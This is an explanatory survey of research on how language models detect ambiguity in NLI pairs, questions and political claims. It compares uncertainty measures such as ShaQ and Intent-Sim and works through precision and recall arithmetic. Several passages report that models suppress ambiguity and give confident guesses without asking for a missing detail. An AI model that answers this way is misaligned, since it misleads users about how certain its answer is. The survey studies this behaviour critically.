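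They also suggest that training discourages models from revealing ambiguity, because people tend to rate direct answers as more helpful. Shore and colleagues similarly suggest that common ways of scoring models reward a confident guess but not admitting uncertainty. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. Testing them would require comparing models that differ only in what their training rewarded.

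AmbigQA's ambiguities also differ from AmbiEnt's. Many come from a missing year, place or version, as in "Who was the president?", so the question is closer to being underspecified than to having two meanings. A missing date might be easier or harder for a model to detect than two ways of grouping the words.

*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) tested whether four newer models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) could find ambiguities that the researchers had planted in business tasks. F1 was above 0.93 for inconsistent information and imprecise definitions, though results varied more for other kinds of ambiguity. But the prompt listed the possible types and told the models to find exactly three in each task. The test also included no clear tasks, so it couldn't measure how often a model would wrongly call a clear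 task ambiguous.

No published scores seem to exist for 2026 models asked directly to detect ambiguity in AmbiEnt. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* uses the dataset for detection, but it estimates a model's uncertainty instead of asking the model directly. A direct test of current models would be simple to run. It would need to define "neutral" and "ambiguous" as separate answers, show both sentences in each pair, and report false alarms as well as the ambiguities found.

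## Using a model's uncertainty to find ambiguous inputs

A program can also look for ambiguity by measuring a model's uncertainty about the label, without asking the model whether the pair is ambiguous. If a pair has two readings with different labels, a model that considers both should be unsure which label to give. Researchers can measure this uncertainty by asking for the label many times and calculating the entropy of the answers. The entropy is 1 bit if the model answers neutral half the time and contradiction half the time, and 0 if it always gives the same label. Researchers hope that ambiguous pairs will have higher entropy than unambiguous ones.

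### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A model might be uncertain for reasons other than ambiguity. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, while epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Two invented pairs illustrate the difference.

- Aleatoric: The premise is "Marta left her glasses by the sink", and the hypothesis is "Marta left something to drink from by the sink." The label is entailment if she left drinking glasses and neutral if she left spectacles. No amount of general knowledge settles which.
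- Epistemic: The premise is "The vet treated an okapi", and the hypothesis is "The vet treated a relative of the giraffe." The premise has one reading and the label is entailment, but a model that doesn't know what an okapi is may waver between entailment and neutral.

A model could split its answers evenly on both pairs, so we can't tell them apart by the entropy of its labels. The difference matters because asking the writer what they meant would settle the label for Marta's glasses but not for the okapi.

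In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out that ambiguity is a poor fit for aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually defined as irreducible, because a clarification removes the ambiguity. They treat ambiguous input as a separate source of uncertainty, although most of the work on AmbiEnt calls it aleatoric.

### Why a confident answer proves nothing

Take the sentence about the cat and the car, and suppose that a model labels each reading correctly. If it takes "I'm afraid" as a worry with probability $w$, it answers neutral with probability $w$ and contradiction otherwise, so the entropy is

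$$H = -w\log_2 w - (1-w)\log_2(1-w)$$

| Probability of the "worry" reading | Entropy | Chance that ten answers are all the same |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.2% |
| 78% (the crowdworkers' split) | 0.76 bits | 8% |
| 98% | 0.14 bits | 82% |

In the last row, someone who samples ten answers will usually get the same answer every time, although the pair is as ambiguous as before. Suppose the same model answers entailment 90% of the time on the okapi pair. Its entropy there is 0.47 bits, so ranking pairs by entropy would put the unambiguous okapi pair above the ambiguous cat pair.

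A 98% preference for one reading is plausible. One instruction-trained Qwen model translated an ambiguous Chinese phrase the same way all 50 times, and a model can pass Liu and colleagues' continuation test while giving one reading almost no weight.

### Evidence from question answering

Goloburda and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence when they compared 16 uncertainty measures on five models, including GPT-4.1. Each of their 539 sets of related questions has one question with a single correct answer, one that accepts any of several answers, and one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. The models almost never asked for the missing detail. They picked an interpretation and answered with apparent confidence, and the measures assigned these answers lower uncertainty than wrong answers to clear questions.

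The researchers scored 16 uncertainty measures by how well each ranked bad answers as more uncertain than good ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random. Any direct answer to a question with a missing detail counted as bad. All 16 measures scored lower when the sample included these unclear questions as well as clear ones. Semantic entropy, which groups repeated answers by meaning before calculating their entropy, fell from 0.59 to 0.44.

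Questions with several correct answers caused the opposite error. A model that knows $N$ equally good answers and spreads its probability evenly gives each one only $1/N$, so it looks unsure even though it could name them all. NLI mostly avoids this problem because each reading of a pair has only one correct label. Overconfidence on ambiguous input is more likely to carry over to NLI, although a question with a missing detail is not quite the same as a sentence with two meanings. The study also left out reasoning models.

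According to Goloburda and colleagues, *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) shows that uncertainty measures can become nearly random under aleatoric uncertainty, and offers a theoretical explanation. One reason to expect this is that even a model that knows everything relevant should spread its answers on an ambiguous input, so a spread no longer indicates ignorance.

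### Simulating what the user meant

Ignoring a possible reading can be the right choice. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023; revised 2025) gives the example of "She's from Boston", which rarely means Boston, Georgia, so an assistant that asked every time would be tiresome. Zhang and Choi wanted to predict when a clarifying question would turn a wrong answer into a right one. A question can do this only if the input is unclear and the model knows enough to answer once it is clarified.

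Their method, Intent-Sim, measures uncertainty over what the user meant instead of over the label:

1. The model reads the pair and generates its most probable clarifying question.
2. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness.
3. A separate NLI model compares the answers, and two answers go into the same group if either entails the other.
4. The share of answers in each group serves as its probability, and the entropy of these shares is the uncertainty score.

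For the cat sentence, the question might be "Are you worried that this happened, or telling me that it did?" If eight simulated answers were for the worry and two were for the bad news, the score would be 0.72 bits. Because the question mentions both readings, the model may take into account one that would otherwise never have affected its label.

The grouping rule could miss pragmatic ambiguities in AmbiEnt, because in many of them one reading entails the other. For example, "Some but not all of the guests have left" entails "at least some of the guests have left", so the rule would put these two readings of "some" into one group, and the measured uncertainty could be zero. Requiring entailment in both directions would avoid this.

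Zhang and Choi tested the method on 504 ambiguous AmbiEnt pairs with two readings each. To see whether clarification helped, they had GPT-3.5 use the dataset's rewrites to write a question and an answer for each reading. The table gives each method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a case where clarification helps higher than one where it doesn't, with 50% being the result of guessing.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
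|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's label | 41.6 | 52.6 |
| Asking whether a follow-up question is needed | 47.7 | 46.2 |
| Entropy of repeated labels | 46.7 | 52.5 |
| Intent-Sim | 53.1 | 54.4 |

Intent-Sim was significantly better than the other methods on both models, but only a little better than guessing. When the researchers allowed questions on 10% of cases, it raised the smaller model's accuracy from 41.0% to 44.3%, about a quarter of the improvement from clarifying everything. Allowing questions on 30% of cases raised accuracy to only 43.1%, less than with 10%. Picking 30% of cases at random should achieve about 30% of the possible improvement, and Intent-Sim achieved 15% on the smaller model and 32% on the larger one.

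Part of the explanation may be how the test counts readings. The accuracies match a setting that weights both readings of each pair equally, rather than favouring the one annotators preferred. Intent-Sim gives each pair one score, whichever reading the user has in mind. If a model gets one reading right without help but needs a clarification for the other, the same score applies to one case where clarification helps and one where it doesn't. If every pair were like this and the AUROC used the same weighting, even a perfect measure of ambiguity would score 50%. Equal weighting also makes no reading dominant, so the Boston problem remains largely untested.

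The clarifications have problems too. The 13B model's accuracy was 28.0% on the original pairs and 49.1% with a clarifying question and answer, but only 26.6% with AmbiEnt's rewrites. Zhang and Choi suggest that the rewrites are less natural because their writers changed as few words as possible. The difference may also arise because some clarifications gave the model new facts. For example, one premise is "Every night, the baby is fed milk", and the hypothesis replaces "every night" with "some nights". The clarifying question was whether the baby gets milk every night or just some nights, which is about what happened rather than what "some" means. The answer "just some nights" would even contradict the premise.

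All 504 pairs are ambiguous, so this experiment can't show whether Intent-Sim separates ambiguous pairs from unambiguous ones. The models also date from 2023 and were weak at NLI, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

### Tracing uncertainty to parts of the input

ShaQ, the method in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, tries to identify which words cause the uncertainty. A language model first marks the ambiguous phrases, or spans, in a pair. It then writes three clarifications for each span and labels the pair five times under every combination of them. If $Y$ is the label, $x$ the pair and $C$ the clarifications, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

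$$H(Y \mid x) = I(Y; C \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y \mid x, c)\big]$$

The last term is the average uncertainty that remains after clarification, and $I(Y;C \mid x)$ is the amount that clarification removes. For Marta's glasses, a competent model has no uncertainty left once the premise specifies which glasses she left, so all of the original uncertainty counts as ambiguity. For the okapi, rewording the premise adds no information about what the animal is, so none of the uncertainty counts as ambiguity.

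This also addresses overconfidence. ShaQ weights the clarifications equally, so a model that would always read "I'm afraid" as expressing worry still has to label the bad-news version. If half the clarifications express each reading and the model labels them correctly, the measured ambiguity is 1 bit, however strongly the model prefers one reading by default. The method no longer requires the model to be uncertain about the original input, but the model must still produce the other reading when prompted to look for one.

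To divide the ambiguity among spans, ShaQ uses Shapley values, a way of sharing a group's earnings among its members that comes from game theory. Let $v$ be the uncertainty that clarifying a set of spans removes. With two spans, the share of span 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\big]$$

which averages the benefit of clarifying it before the other span and after it.

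The premise "Marta saw that Ruth had left her glasses by the sink" entails the hypothesis "Ruth's spectacles were by the sink" only if "her" means Ruth's and "glasses" means spectacles. Otherwise the pair is neutral. If the four combinations of meanings are equally likely, the uncertainty about the label is 0.81 bits. Clarifying either word alone removes 0.31 bits on average, and clarifying the other word then removes the remaining 0.50. Each word's Shapley value is the average of these two amounts, about 0.41, and the two values add up to 0.81. Leave-one-out, a simpler method, counts only the uncertainty a word removes when it is clarified last. It would assign 0.50 bits to each word, for a total of 1.00, which is more than the original uncertainty.

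### ShaQ's results on AmbiEnt

The researchers used GPT-5.4 mini to test ShaQ on 150 AmbiEnt pairs, half of them ambiguous. The AUROC is the chance that a method gives an ambiguous pair a higher score than an unambiguous one. The F1 scores use the best threshold the researchers found for each method.

| Method | What it measures | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of repeated answers | 57.6 | 42.2 |
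| Self-consistency | How often repeated answers disagree | 59.3 | 47.9 |
| Deep ensembles | Spread of answers when the examples in the prompt change | 59.0 | 56.4 |
| ICE | Ambiguity from clarifications of the whole input | 55.4 | 57.3 |
| Leave-one-out | Ambiguity from each span after clarifying the rest | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| ShaQ | Ambiguity from all spans together | 77.7 | 73.8 |

Measures based on repeated answers did little better than guessing, as one would expect if the model usually settles on one reading. ShaQ did much better, by a margin too large to be due to chance, although with 150 pairs its true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 85%. ShaQ is also the only method in the table that beats the F1 of about 67 from flagging every pair. With two Gemini models, its AUROC was 76.5% and 72.0%, while ICE's stayed close to 51%.

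ShaQ's lead over ICE must come from how it produces and combines its clarifications, not from the Shapley values. Its detection score is the sum of the Shapley values for all spans, which always equals $I(Y;C \mid x)$, the quantity that ICE also estimates. Using only the largest span value gave almost the same AUROC, 77.8%.

The initial search for spans is a likely cause. Its prompt defines an ambiguity as a difference in interpretation that can change the NLI label, and includes worked examples of ambiguous and unambiguous pairs. The model is therefore doing something close to direct detection before ShaQ measures any uncertainty. The baseline scores fit this explanation. They imply that roughly three-quarters of the pairs in which the model marked two or more spans were ambiguous, compared with half of the full sample, so the number of spans already helps predict ambiguity. A useful control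 would flag a pair whenever the model marks any span and skip the remaining steps.

Both sentences are ambiguous in a third of the sample's ambiguous pairs, compared with 6.9% in AmbiEnt as a whole. These pairs contain more ambiguous phrases, which may make them easier to detect with a method that searches for phrases.

AmbiEnt has no uncertainty scores for individual phrases, so the experiment doesn't test whether ShaQ attributes uncertainty to the right words. But AmbiEnt's rewrites could provide a partial check. In the cat pair, both rewrites replace "I'm afraid", so ShaQ should attribute most of the uncertainty to that phrase.

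### Measuring the spread of interpretations

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that methods like ICE don't need to generate answers. They prompt a model for clarifications, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups. If each interpretation leads to exactly one answer and no two share an answer, this entropy equals the entropy of the answers, so generating the answers only adds computation.

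When those conditions fail, a model's answers can hide real ambiguity or suggest ambiguity that isn't there. In NLI, for example, a model might label both the "I'm worried" and the "I'm sorry to share that" versions neutral, which would hide the ambiguity. It might also give different labels to "I'm worried" and "I'm concerned", which would make two wordings of the same reading look like different readings. Nahum and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty does affect answer-based measures. When they kept the inputs and clarifications fixed but used a smaller model to answer, AUROC on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 points.

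Across three datasets of ambiguous questions, their best method averaged 63.3% AUROC, compared with 60.9% for the best answer-based method, and generated only 1/26 to 1/4 as much output. Most of the AUROC gain came from questions that a program has to turn into database queries, where one interpretation can have many correct queries. The two approaches were about equal on AmbigQA. The reduction in output is therefore more convincing than the gain in AUROC.

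Nahum and colleagues didn't test the method on AmbiEnt, where answers help determine which ambiguities count, a use their argument mostly sets aside. A method that measures only the spread of interpretations would flag "John and Anna are married" even with the hypothesis "Anna is married". AmbiEnt counts this pair as unambiguous because the hypothesis is true whether or not they are married to each other. Nahum and colleagues call this latent ambiguity and argue that it can matter later in a conversation, which is reasonable for an assistant. But on AmbiEnt, flagging the pair would be a false alarm unless the prompt asked only for readings that change the label.

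One version of their method also weights interpretations by the likelihood a model assigns them. This helps an assistant decide whether to ask for clarification, but an ambiguous sentence can still have low entropy, as the cat sentence did. If the model gives one reading a 98% likelihood, the entropy is again only 0.14 bits. For finding ambiguous text, the number of distinct readings may be more useful than their entropy.

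### Which readings a model can act on

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity in the world from ambiguity for a particular model. Its example is the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model may answer confidently because it knows about only one of the films, so its low uncertainty does not mean the question is unambiguous.

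CircleClar estimates which valid answers a model can reach. It asks the model several times for all plausible answers, then has it write a clarified question for each one. The model answers each clarified question repeatedly, and the method keeps the original answer only if the model gives it often enough. More than one remaining answer indicates ambiguity. The result is a set, so an unlikely answer counts as much as a likely one. In tests on questions and database queries, CircleClar recovered the set of answers better than the alternatives in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

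CircleClar treats clarifications with the same answer as equivalent, which matches AmbiEnt's definition of ambiguity better than counting interpretations does. To adapt it to NLI, researchers could ask the model to rewrite the pair once for each of the three labels, so that the label is correct, and then check whether the model gives that label to the rewritten pair. The labels that pass this check would form a predicted label set, which researchers could score by exact match.

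But a rewrite can also lead back to the intended label by adding a fact. In the visiting aunt example, both entailment and contradiction would pass the check, although the correct label is neutral. ShaQ and the method of Nahum and colleagues could fail in the same way, so on AmbiEnt all these methods would need a separate check for added facts.

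## Finding political claims that mislead through ambiguity

A politician can use an ambiguous sentence to suggest something false, then claim to have meant something else when challenged. Liu and colleagues (2023) describe ambiguity as a way to mislead listeners while avoiding accountability, and in a case study they used one of their NLI classifiers to look for real political claims that do this.

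### Ambiguous claims and misleading claims

The invented claim "All of the mayor's promises have not been kept" could mean that she has kept none of them, or only that she hasn't kept all of them. There are three questions to ask about it, and each needs different evidence.

- Does it have two readings? Anyone who knows English can judge this from the sentence.
- Is it true on one reading and false on the other? This depends on the facts. If the mayor kept nine promises out of ten, it is true that she hasn't kept every one and false that she has kept none. If she kept none, the claim is true on both readings, and the ambiguity doesn't matter to a fact-checker.
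- Does it mislead because hearers take the false reading? This depends on the audience. If she kept nine out of ten, the claim misleads people who think that she kept none, but not people who understand it the other way.

A claim can also mislead without being ambiguous. For example, "The mayor broke her promise about the library" might be clear and true but leave out that she kept nine others.

An NLI classifier can help determine only whether a claim has two readings. It has no information about the mayor's record or how voters understood the sentence.

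### How a paraphrase can expose a reading

A paraphrase of an ambiguous sentence either keeps the ambiguity or settles on one reading. Liu and colleagues used this to turn a single claim into NLI pairs. For each claim, they

1. had InstructGPT paraphrase it five times, with some randomness so that the paraphrases would vary;
2. made five pairs, each with the claim as the premise and one paraphrase as the hypothesis;
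3. ran their multilabel WANLI model, which had the best macro F1 of their six classifiers, on each pair;
4. flagged the claim as ambiguous if the model predicted two or more labels for any of the pairs.

Suppose one paraphrase is "The mayor has kept none of her promises." If the claim means that she has kept none, it entails the paraphrase. If it means that she hasn't kept every one, the paraphrase is neutral, because she may have kept some. The label set is {entailment, neutral}, so the method flags the claim, and the paraphrase shows the user one of the readings. An accurate paraphrase of an unambiguous claim should get only the entailment label.

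Some paraphrases express one reading of a claim without revealing that the claim is ambiguous. "The mayor hasn't kept every promise" follows whether the claim means that the mayor kept no promises or that the mayor didn't keep all of them. When one reading entails the other, only a paraphrase of the stronger reading produces a second label.

A paraphrase close to the original wording probably won't help either. If the hypothesis is an exact copy of the claim, people normally read both the same way, and a classifier will almost certainly predict only entailment. Taken strictly, AmbiEnt's definition would still give the pair two labels, because a reader could interpret the premise one way and the hypothesis the other.

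This is a good reason to use several paraphrases. If 30% of a model's paraphrases express the stronger reading, five independent ones have an 83% chance of exposing it. But if only 2% do, five would still miss most cases, exposing the stronger reading just 10% of the time.

A second label can also appear when there is no ambiguity. For example, a paraphrase might add a small detail that isn't in the claim, such as that the mayor is new. Annotators often overlook such details, so a classifier trained on their labels may well predict both entailment and neutral.

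### Three flagged claims

Liu and colleagues print three claims that the method flagged, along with the ratings from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site.

The claim "When President Obama was elected, the market crashed" could be only about timing or could mean that his election caused the crash. One of InstructGPT's paraphrases began "The stock market reacted immediately to President Obama's election in 2008". The classifier predicted both entailment, which fit the causal reading, and neutral, which fit the timing reading. PolitiFact rated the claim "barely true", which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity the fact-checker had noticed.

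The speaker could add "but for unrelated reasons" without contradiction, so the causal suggestion is an implicature. It counts as a reading in AmbiEnt, but it would not under a stricter definition.

The claim is a plausible example of misleading language on either definition. Share prices had been falling sharply for weeks before the November 2008 election, so anyone who read the claim as being about cause would have got a poor explanation of the crash. It is less clear that the timing reading is true, because the claim is vague about how close together the events have to be and how big a fall counts as a crash.

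The prediction also doesn't show that the classifier detected the causal suggestion. The paraphrase adds "in 2008", although Obama won two elections, and "immediately", which is more specific than "when". It also replaces "crashed" with "reacted", which could mean that prices rose or fell. Any of these changes could have led the classifier to add the neutral label. Researchers could change one phrase at a time to find out which one did.

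Another claim, which PolitiFact rated true, was that Rhode Island is "almost dead last" in how long first-degree murderers must serve before they can apply for parole. InstructGPT paraphrased this as Rhode Island being "one of the states where murderers must spend the longest time in prison", and the classifier predicted all three labels. According to Liu and colleagues, "dead last" can mean either the shortest time or the longest, depending on one's stance.

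This is a weak example of ambiguity. Being last in length of time most naturally means having the shortest time. Someone who thinks long sentences are unjust might rank the states the other way round, but the claim explicitly ranks them by length. InstructGPT may have made a mistake, in which case the correct label is contradiction. Even if both readings are plausible, they justify only entailment and contradiction, so the classifier's neutral label is wrong.

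If "dead last" is ambiguous, the claim is presumably true on one reading and false on the other. But it would mislead only people who concluded that Rhode Island was unusually strict. The rest of the speech probably made the speaker's meaning obvious.

The last claim is that Donald Trump "even said, on his very first day in office, he would require" every American school to allow guns in classrooms. PolitiFact rated it true as well. The claim is syntactically ambiguous because "on his very first day in office" can describe when he said it or when he would impose the requirement. In InstructGPT's paraphrase, Trump said it on his first day. The claim entails this paraphrase if the phrase describes when he spoke, and is neutral toward it if the phrase describes when he would act, so the classifier correctly predicted both entailment and neutral.

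But if the speaker made this claim before Trump took office, hardly anyone would have misunderstood it, because he couldn't yet have said anything on his first day. The other reading is plausible only to someone who sees the sentence later without a date. So the classifier's best example of detecting ambiguity is probably not a misleading claim.

### Results on 200 fact-checked claims

To test the method, Liu and colleagues used the 200 claims in the development set of ClaimDecomp, a dataset from *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022). They read PolitiFact's article on each claim and marked whether the article described a problem of ambiguity or of factual accuracy, regardless of whether they saw an ambiguity themselves.

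The method flagged 88.8% of the claims that had been marked as ambiguous (its recall). Its precision was 12.4%, so only about one in eight flagged claims had been marked as ambiguous. These results are for 2023 models, which are much weaker than current ones.

The recall sounds impressive, but a program that flags every claim has a recall of 100%. So we need to know how many claims the method flagged. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of claims that Liu and colleagues marked as ambiguous, and $f$ the share that the method flagged. Both $b \times \text{recall}$ and $f \times \text{precision}$ equal the share of claims that were both marked and flagged, so

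$$f = \frac{b \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = \frac{0.888}{0.124}\,b \approx 7.2\,b$$

The method can't flag more than 100% of the claims, so $b$ can be at most about 14%, or 27 of the 200 claims. The table shows what different base rates would imply. The last column compares the method's precision with the precision from flagging claims at random, which equals the base rate.

| Base rate | Share of claims flagged | Precision compared with random flagging |
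|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 2.5 times as high |
| 9% | 64% | 1.4 times as high |
| 12.4% | 89% | the same |
| 14% | 100% | 0.9 times as high |

The same precision and recall could therefore come from a fairly useful detector or from one no better than chance. Liu and colleagues don't give the base rate in the paper, but they released their annotations and the method's results with their code, so other researchers can work it out by counting the claims.

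With at most 27 marked claims, no possible recall rounds to 88.8%. The closest is 8/9, or 88.89%, which becomes 88.8% if truncated instead of rounded. If it was truncated and both figures come from a single run of the classifier, only two sets of counts also fit the precision.

| | If 18 claims were marked | If 27 claims were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked claims that the method flagged | 16 | 24 |
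| All flagged claims | 129 | 193 |
| Unmarked claims flagged by mistake | 113 of 182 (62%) | 169 of 173 (98%) |
| Marked claims among those not flagged | 2 of 71 | 3 of 7 |

If 27 claims were marked, the method was useless. It flagged nearly everything, and flagging literally everything would have had a higher precision, 13.5%.

If 18 of the 200 claims were marked as ambiguous, the flags were slightly useful. A fact-checker who reviewed just the flagged claims would have skipped 71 claims and missed only two ambiguous ones. They would have reviewed about eight claims for each ambiguous one they found, compared with about eleven if they had reviewed all 200. If the flags were unrelated to ambiguity, a result this good would occur only about 2% of the time. But with so few ambiguous claims, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 97%.

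This reconstruction would not apply if Liu and colleagues averaged the figures over several runs, as they did in their main tests of these classifiers.

### Why five paraphrases multiply false alarms

Checking several paraphrases gives the method more chances to find a hidden reading, but also more chances to make a mistake. If the classifier wrongly predicts a second label for a share $q$ of the paraphrases of clear claims, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of flagging a clear claim is

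$$1-(1-q)^5$$

An error rate of 5% per paraphrase becomes 23% per claim, 10% becomes 41%, and 20% becomes 67%.

If 18 claims were marked, the classifier flagged 62% of clear claims, which requires an error rate of only about 18% per paraphrase. By the same calculation, a recall of 89% requires it to predict a second label for only 36% of the paraphrases of ambiguous claims. It would then be twice as likely to predict a second label for a paraphrase of an ambiguous claim as for a paraphrase of a clear one. After five paraphrases, it would be only 1.4 times as likely to flag an ambiguous claim as a clear one.

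The table shows how other rules would perform with these error rates and a base rate of 9%.

| Rule for flagging a claim | Recall | Clear claims flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only paraphrase gets two or more labels | 36% | 18% | 17% |
| At least one of five does | 89% | 62% | 12% |
| At least two of five do | 58% | 22% | 21% |

These figures are only illustrative, since errors on paraphrases of the same claim are unlikely to be independent. The classifier might misjudge every paraphrase of a long or unusual claim. If so, the error rate per paraphrase must be higher than 18%, and the harm and the benefit of extra paraphrases are both smaller. A rule that requires two paraphrases would also miss claims for which InstructGPT produced the revealing reading only once.

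Liu and colleagues tuned the classifier's low threshold on AmbiEnt. The share of political claims in which a fact-checker mentions ambiguity is much smaller than the share of AmbiEnt pairs that are ambiguous, so the same threshold produces more false alarms for every correct detection. Raising it would lower recall, but fact-checkers with limited time might accept that to get fewer false alarms.

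Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes about entailment. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) compared GPT-4o with an older NLI classifier at checking whether a sentence entails a claim that a program has extracted from it. They labelled 80 claims themselves. GPT-4o's answers differed from their labels on 5 claims, and the classifier's differed on 32 in one setup and 12 in another. The sample is small and Liu and colleagues used a different classifier, but the result suggests that replacing theirs would be an easy improvement. The new model could still correctly flag ambiguities that are harmless.

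### Ambiguities that fact-checkers didn't mention

Liu and colleagues defend the low precision by noting that many of the false positives, such as the claim about Trump's first day, were ambiguous in ways the fact-checker hadn't mentioned. They see this as a sign that such tools could help writers anticipate misunderstandings.

A fact-checker has no reason to discuss an ambiguity that nobody would notice or that doesn't affect the verdict. The labels therefore record something closer to whether an ambiguity mattered, while the classifier is meant to detect any ambiguity. Even a perfect detector of ambiguity would have had low precision against these labels.

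But finding ambiguities among the flagged claims doesn't show that the flags were helpful. Anyone who reads political claims closely will find second readings in many of them, including those the method didn't flag. Suppose that 18 claims were marked as ambiguous and that half of the others, flagged or not, turned out to be ambiguous too. Precision would rise from 12% to about 57%, but about 51% of the unflagged claims would also be ambiguous, so a user would learn very little from the flags.

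A fair test would mix flagged and unflagged claims and give them to judges who don't know which are which. The judges would write out any plausible readings, and fact-checkers would then give a verdict on each one. This would show whether flagged claims are more often ambiguous than unflagged ones, and more often true on one reading and false on another. To find out whether the claims mislead people, researchers would have to show them to ordinary readers in their original context and ask questions such as "Does Rhode Island keep murderers in prison for longer than most states?"

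Without its original context, a claim in a dataset can be unclear in ways that it wasn't for its audience. *The Case for Assessing Claim Difficulty in Automatic Fact-Checking* (Singh, Das and colleagues, 2021) discusses a claim that PolitiFact rated mostly false: "Midtown crime is up by 30 percent the last quarter." A web search for the claim returned results about Manhattan. The dataset noted that the claim was about Florida, but that wasn't enough to identify the city, and "last quarter" can't be placed without a date. People who heard the claim at the time presumably knew which Midtown the speaker meant.

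Singh and colleagues list five things that make claims hard to check, including ambiguity and unreliable evidence. They count missing information as ambiguity, whereas AmbiEnt tries to exclude it. They also warn that removing context can change the correct verdict. PolitiFact's writers could rate the Midtown claim because they knew what it was about, but someone who has only the sentence should answer that there isn't enough information. A dataset that copies PolitiFact's verdict without the context therefore mislabels the sentence.

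### Excluding or labelling ambiguous claims

Once a fact-checking system has found an ambiguous claim, the simplest option is to leave the claim out. According to Singh and colleagues, an early fact-checking dataset from 2014 excluded such claims.

Claimify, the system that Metropolitansky and Larson built, does this more selectively. It extracts checkable claims from long answers written by language models. Before it extracts anything from a sentence, it asks a model to look for two kinds of ambiguity:

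- Referential ambiguity affects words such as "they" and "the policy" in "They will update the policy next year."
- Structural ambiguity is what AmbiEnt calls syntactic. In one example, AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B." Either both companies made progress in both fields, or Company A did so in energy and Company B in agriculture.

The model then judges whether the context resolves the ambiguity, which it does if a group of readers would probably agree on the correct interpretation. If the context mentions that Company A builds solar panels and Company B helps farms save water, readers would probably match each company with its own field. If it describes both only as "environmental pioneers", they couldn't. Claimify labels a sentence that stays ambiguous "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it, even if other parts are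 clear.

Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Three annotators labelled 6,490 sentences from these answers, but only for whether each contained a factual claim. Those labels can't show how often Claimify is right about ambiguity.

The rule is sensible for checking a long answer, where skipping a few sentences does less harm than judging a claim the text didn't make. It is less suitable for political claims, because a politician could avoid a fact-check by being ambiguous enough. The readers' agreement standard still works well when nearly everyone takes the false reading, because the system would then treat the ambiguity as resolved and check that reading. The Obama claim might not reach this step, since a causal suggestion is neither a referential nor a structural ambiguity.

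Another option is to keep the claim and give it a special label. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025), in *DIS2DIS*, describe the label "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking", which the AVeriTeC dataset uses when there are reasons both to support and to refute a claim. They object that cherry-picking is only one kind of ambiguity and implies that the speaker intended it. The label also doesn't fit the many cases where the evidence doesn't conflict. If everyone agrees that the mayor kept nine promises out of ten, the only open question is what the claim means.

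### Keeping the disagreement and weighting the readings

A system could also keep annotators' disagreement about a claim instead of forcing a single verdict. Two versions of the same dataset took different approaches, and the one in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021) used single verdicts. The researchers turned yes-or-no questions from a search engine into nearly 11,000 claims and matched them with sections of Wikipedia articles. When a section seemed relevant, five annotators judged whether it supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Their agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.36), and the researchers used a statistical method to combine the judgements into a single label.

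The later version, AmbiFC, keeps the annotators' disagreement. According to Staliūnaitė and Vlachos, its creators trained models to predict the distribution of annotators' labels and found that disagreement was related to the kinds of inference a claim required. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend predicting the distribution for NLI too, but a distribution doesn't show why annotators disagreed.

Most of the disagreements in the 2021 data involved the label "neutral". Thorne and colleagues report 20,366 between "supported" and "neutral", 10,778 between "refuted" and "neutral", and 6,248 between "supported" and "refuted". Many of the disagreements involving "neutral" may be about whether the evidence is strong enough. Disagreement between "supported" and "refuted" is the more relevant sign of a claim that is true on one reading and false on the other.

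Evidence can directly conflict even when a claim has only one reading. For 15% of claims, one section of the article supported the claim and another refuted it. A typical example is the claim that the legal drinking age is 18, which has one meaning but doesn't specify the country, so it is true of the UK and false of the US.

Weighting the readings would preserve more information than counting votes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, discuss a related problem, which is how to set standards of truthfulness for AI systems. They propose that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. To apply a standard like this to an ambiguous statement, one could calculate

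$$P(\text{false}) = \sum_{r} w_r\,P(\text{false}\mid r)$$

where $w_r$ is the share of hearers who would take reading $r$. If the mayor kept nine promises out of ten and 70% of hearers take the claim to mean that she kept none, the result is 0.7.

This number combines two of the things a fact-checker has to determine: whether each reading is false and how many people take it. But a clear claim that the evidence makes 70% likely to be false gets the same score, so the score alone is no better than a split vote at distinguishing ambiguity from uncertain evidence. Publishing the weights and verdicts separately would be more informative.

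The weights are also hard to determine. Evans and colleagues recommend judging what a system said instead of the harm it caused, because tracing harm is expensive and people often don't realise that they have been deceived. Estimating how hearers understood a claim raises some of the same problems. A survey could measure their understanding, but the results might differ between the mayor's supporters and her opponents. Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truthfulness. Such a body could also favour a side by choosing which readings count as plausible.

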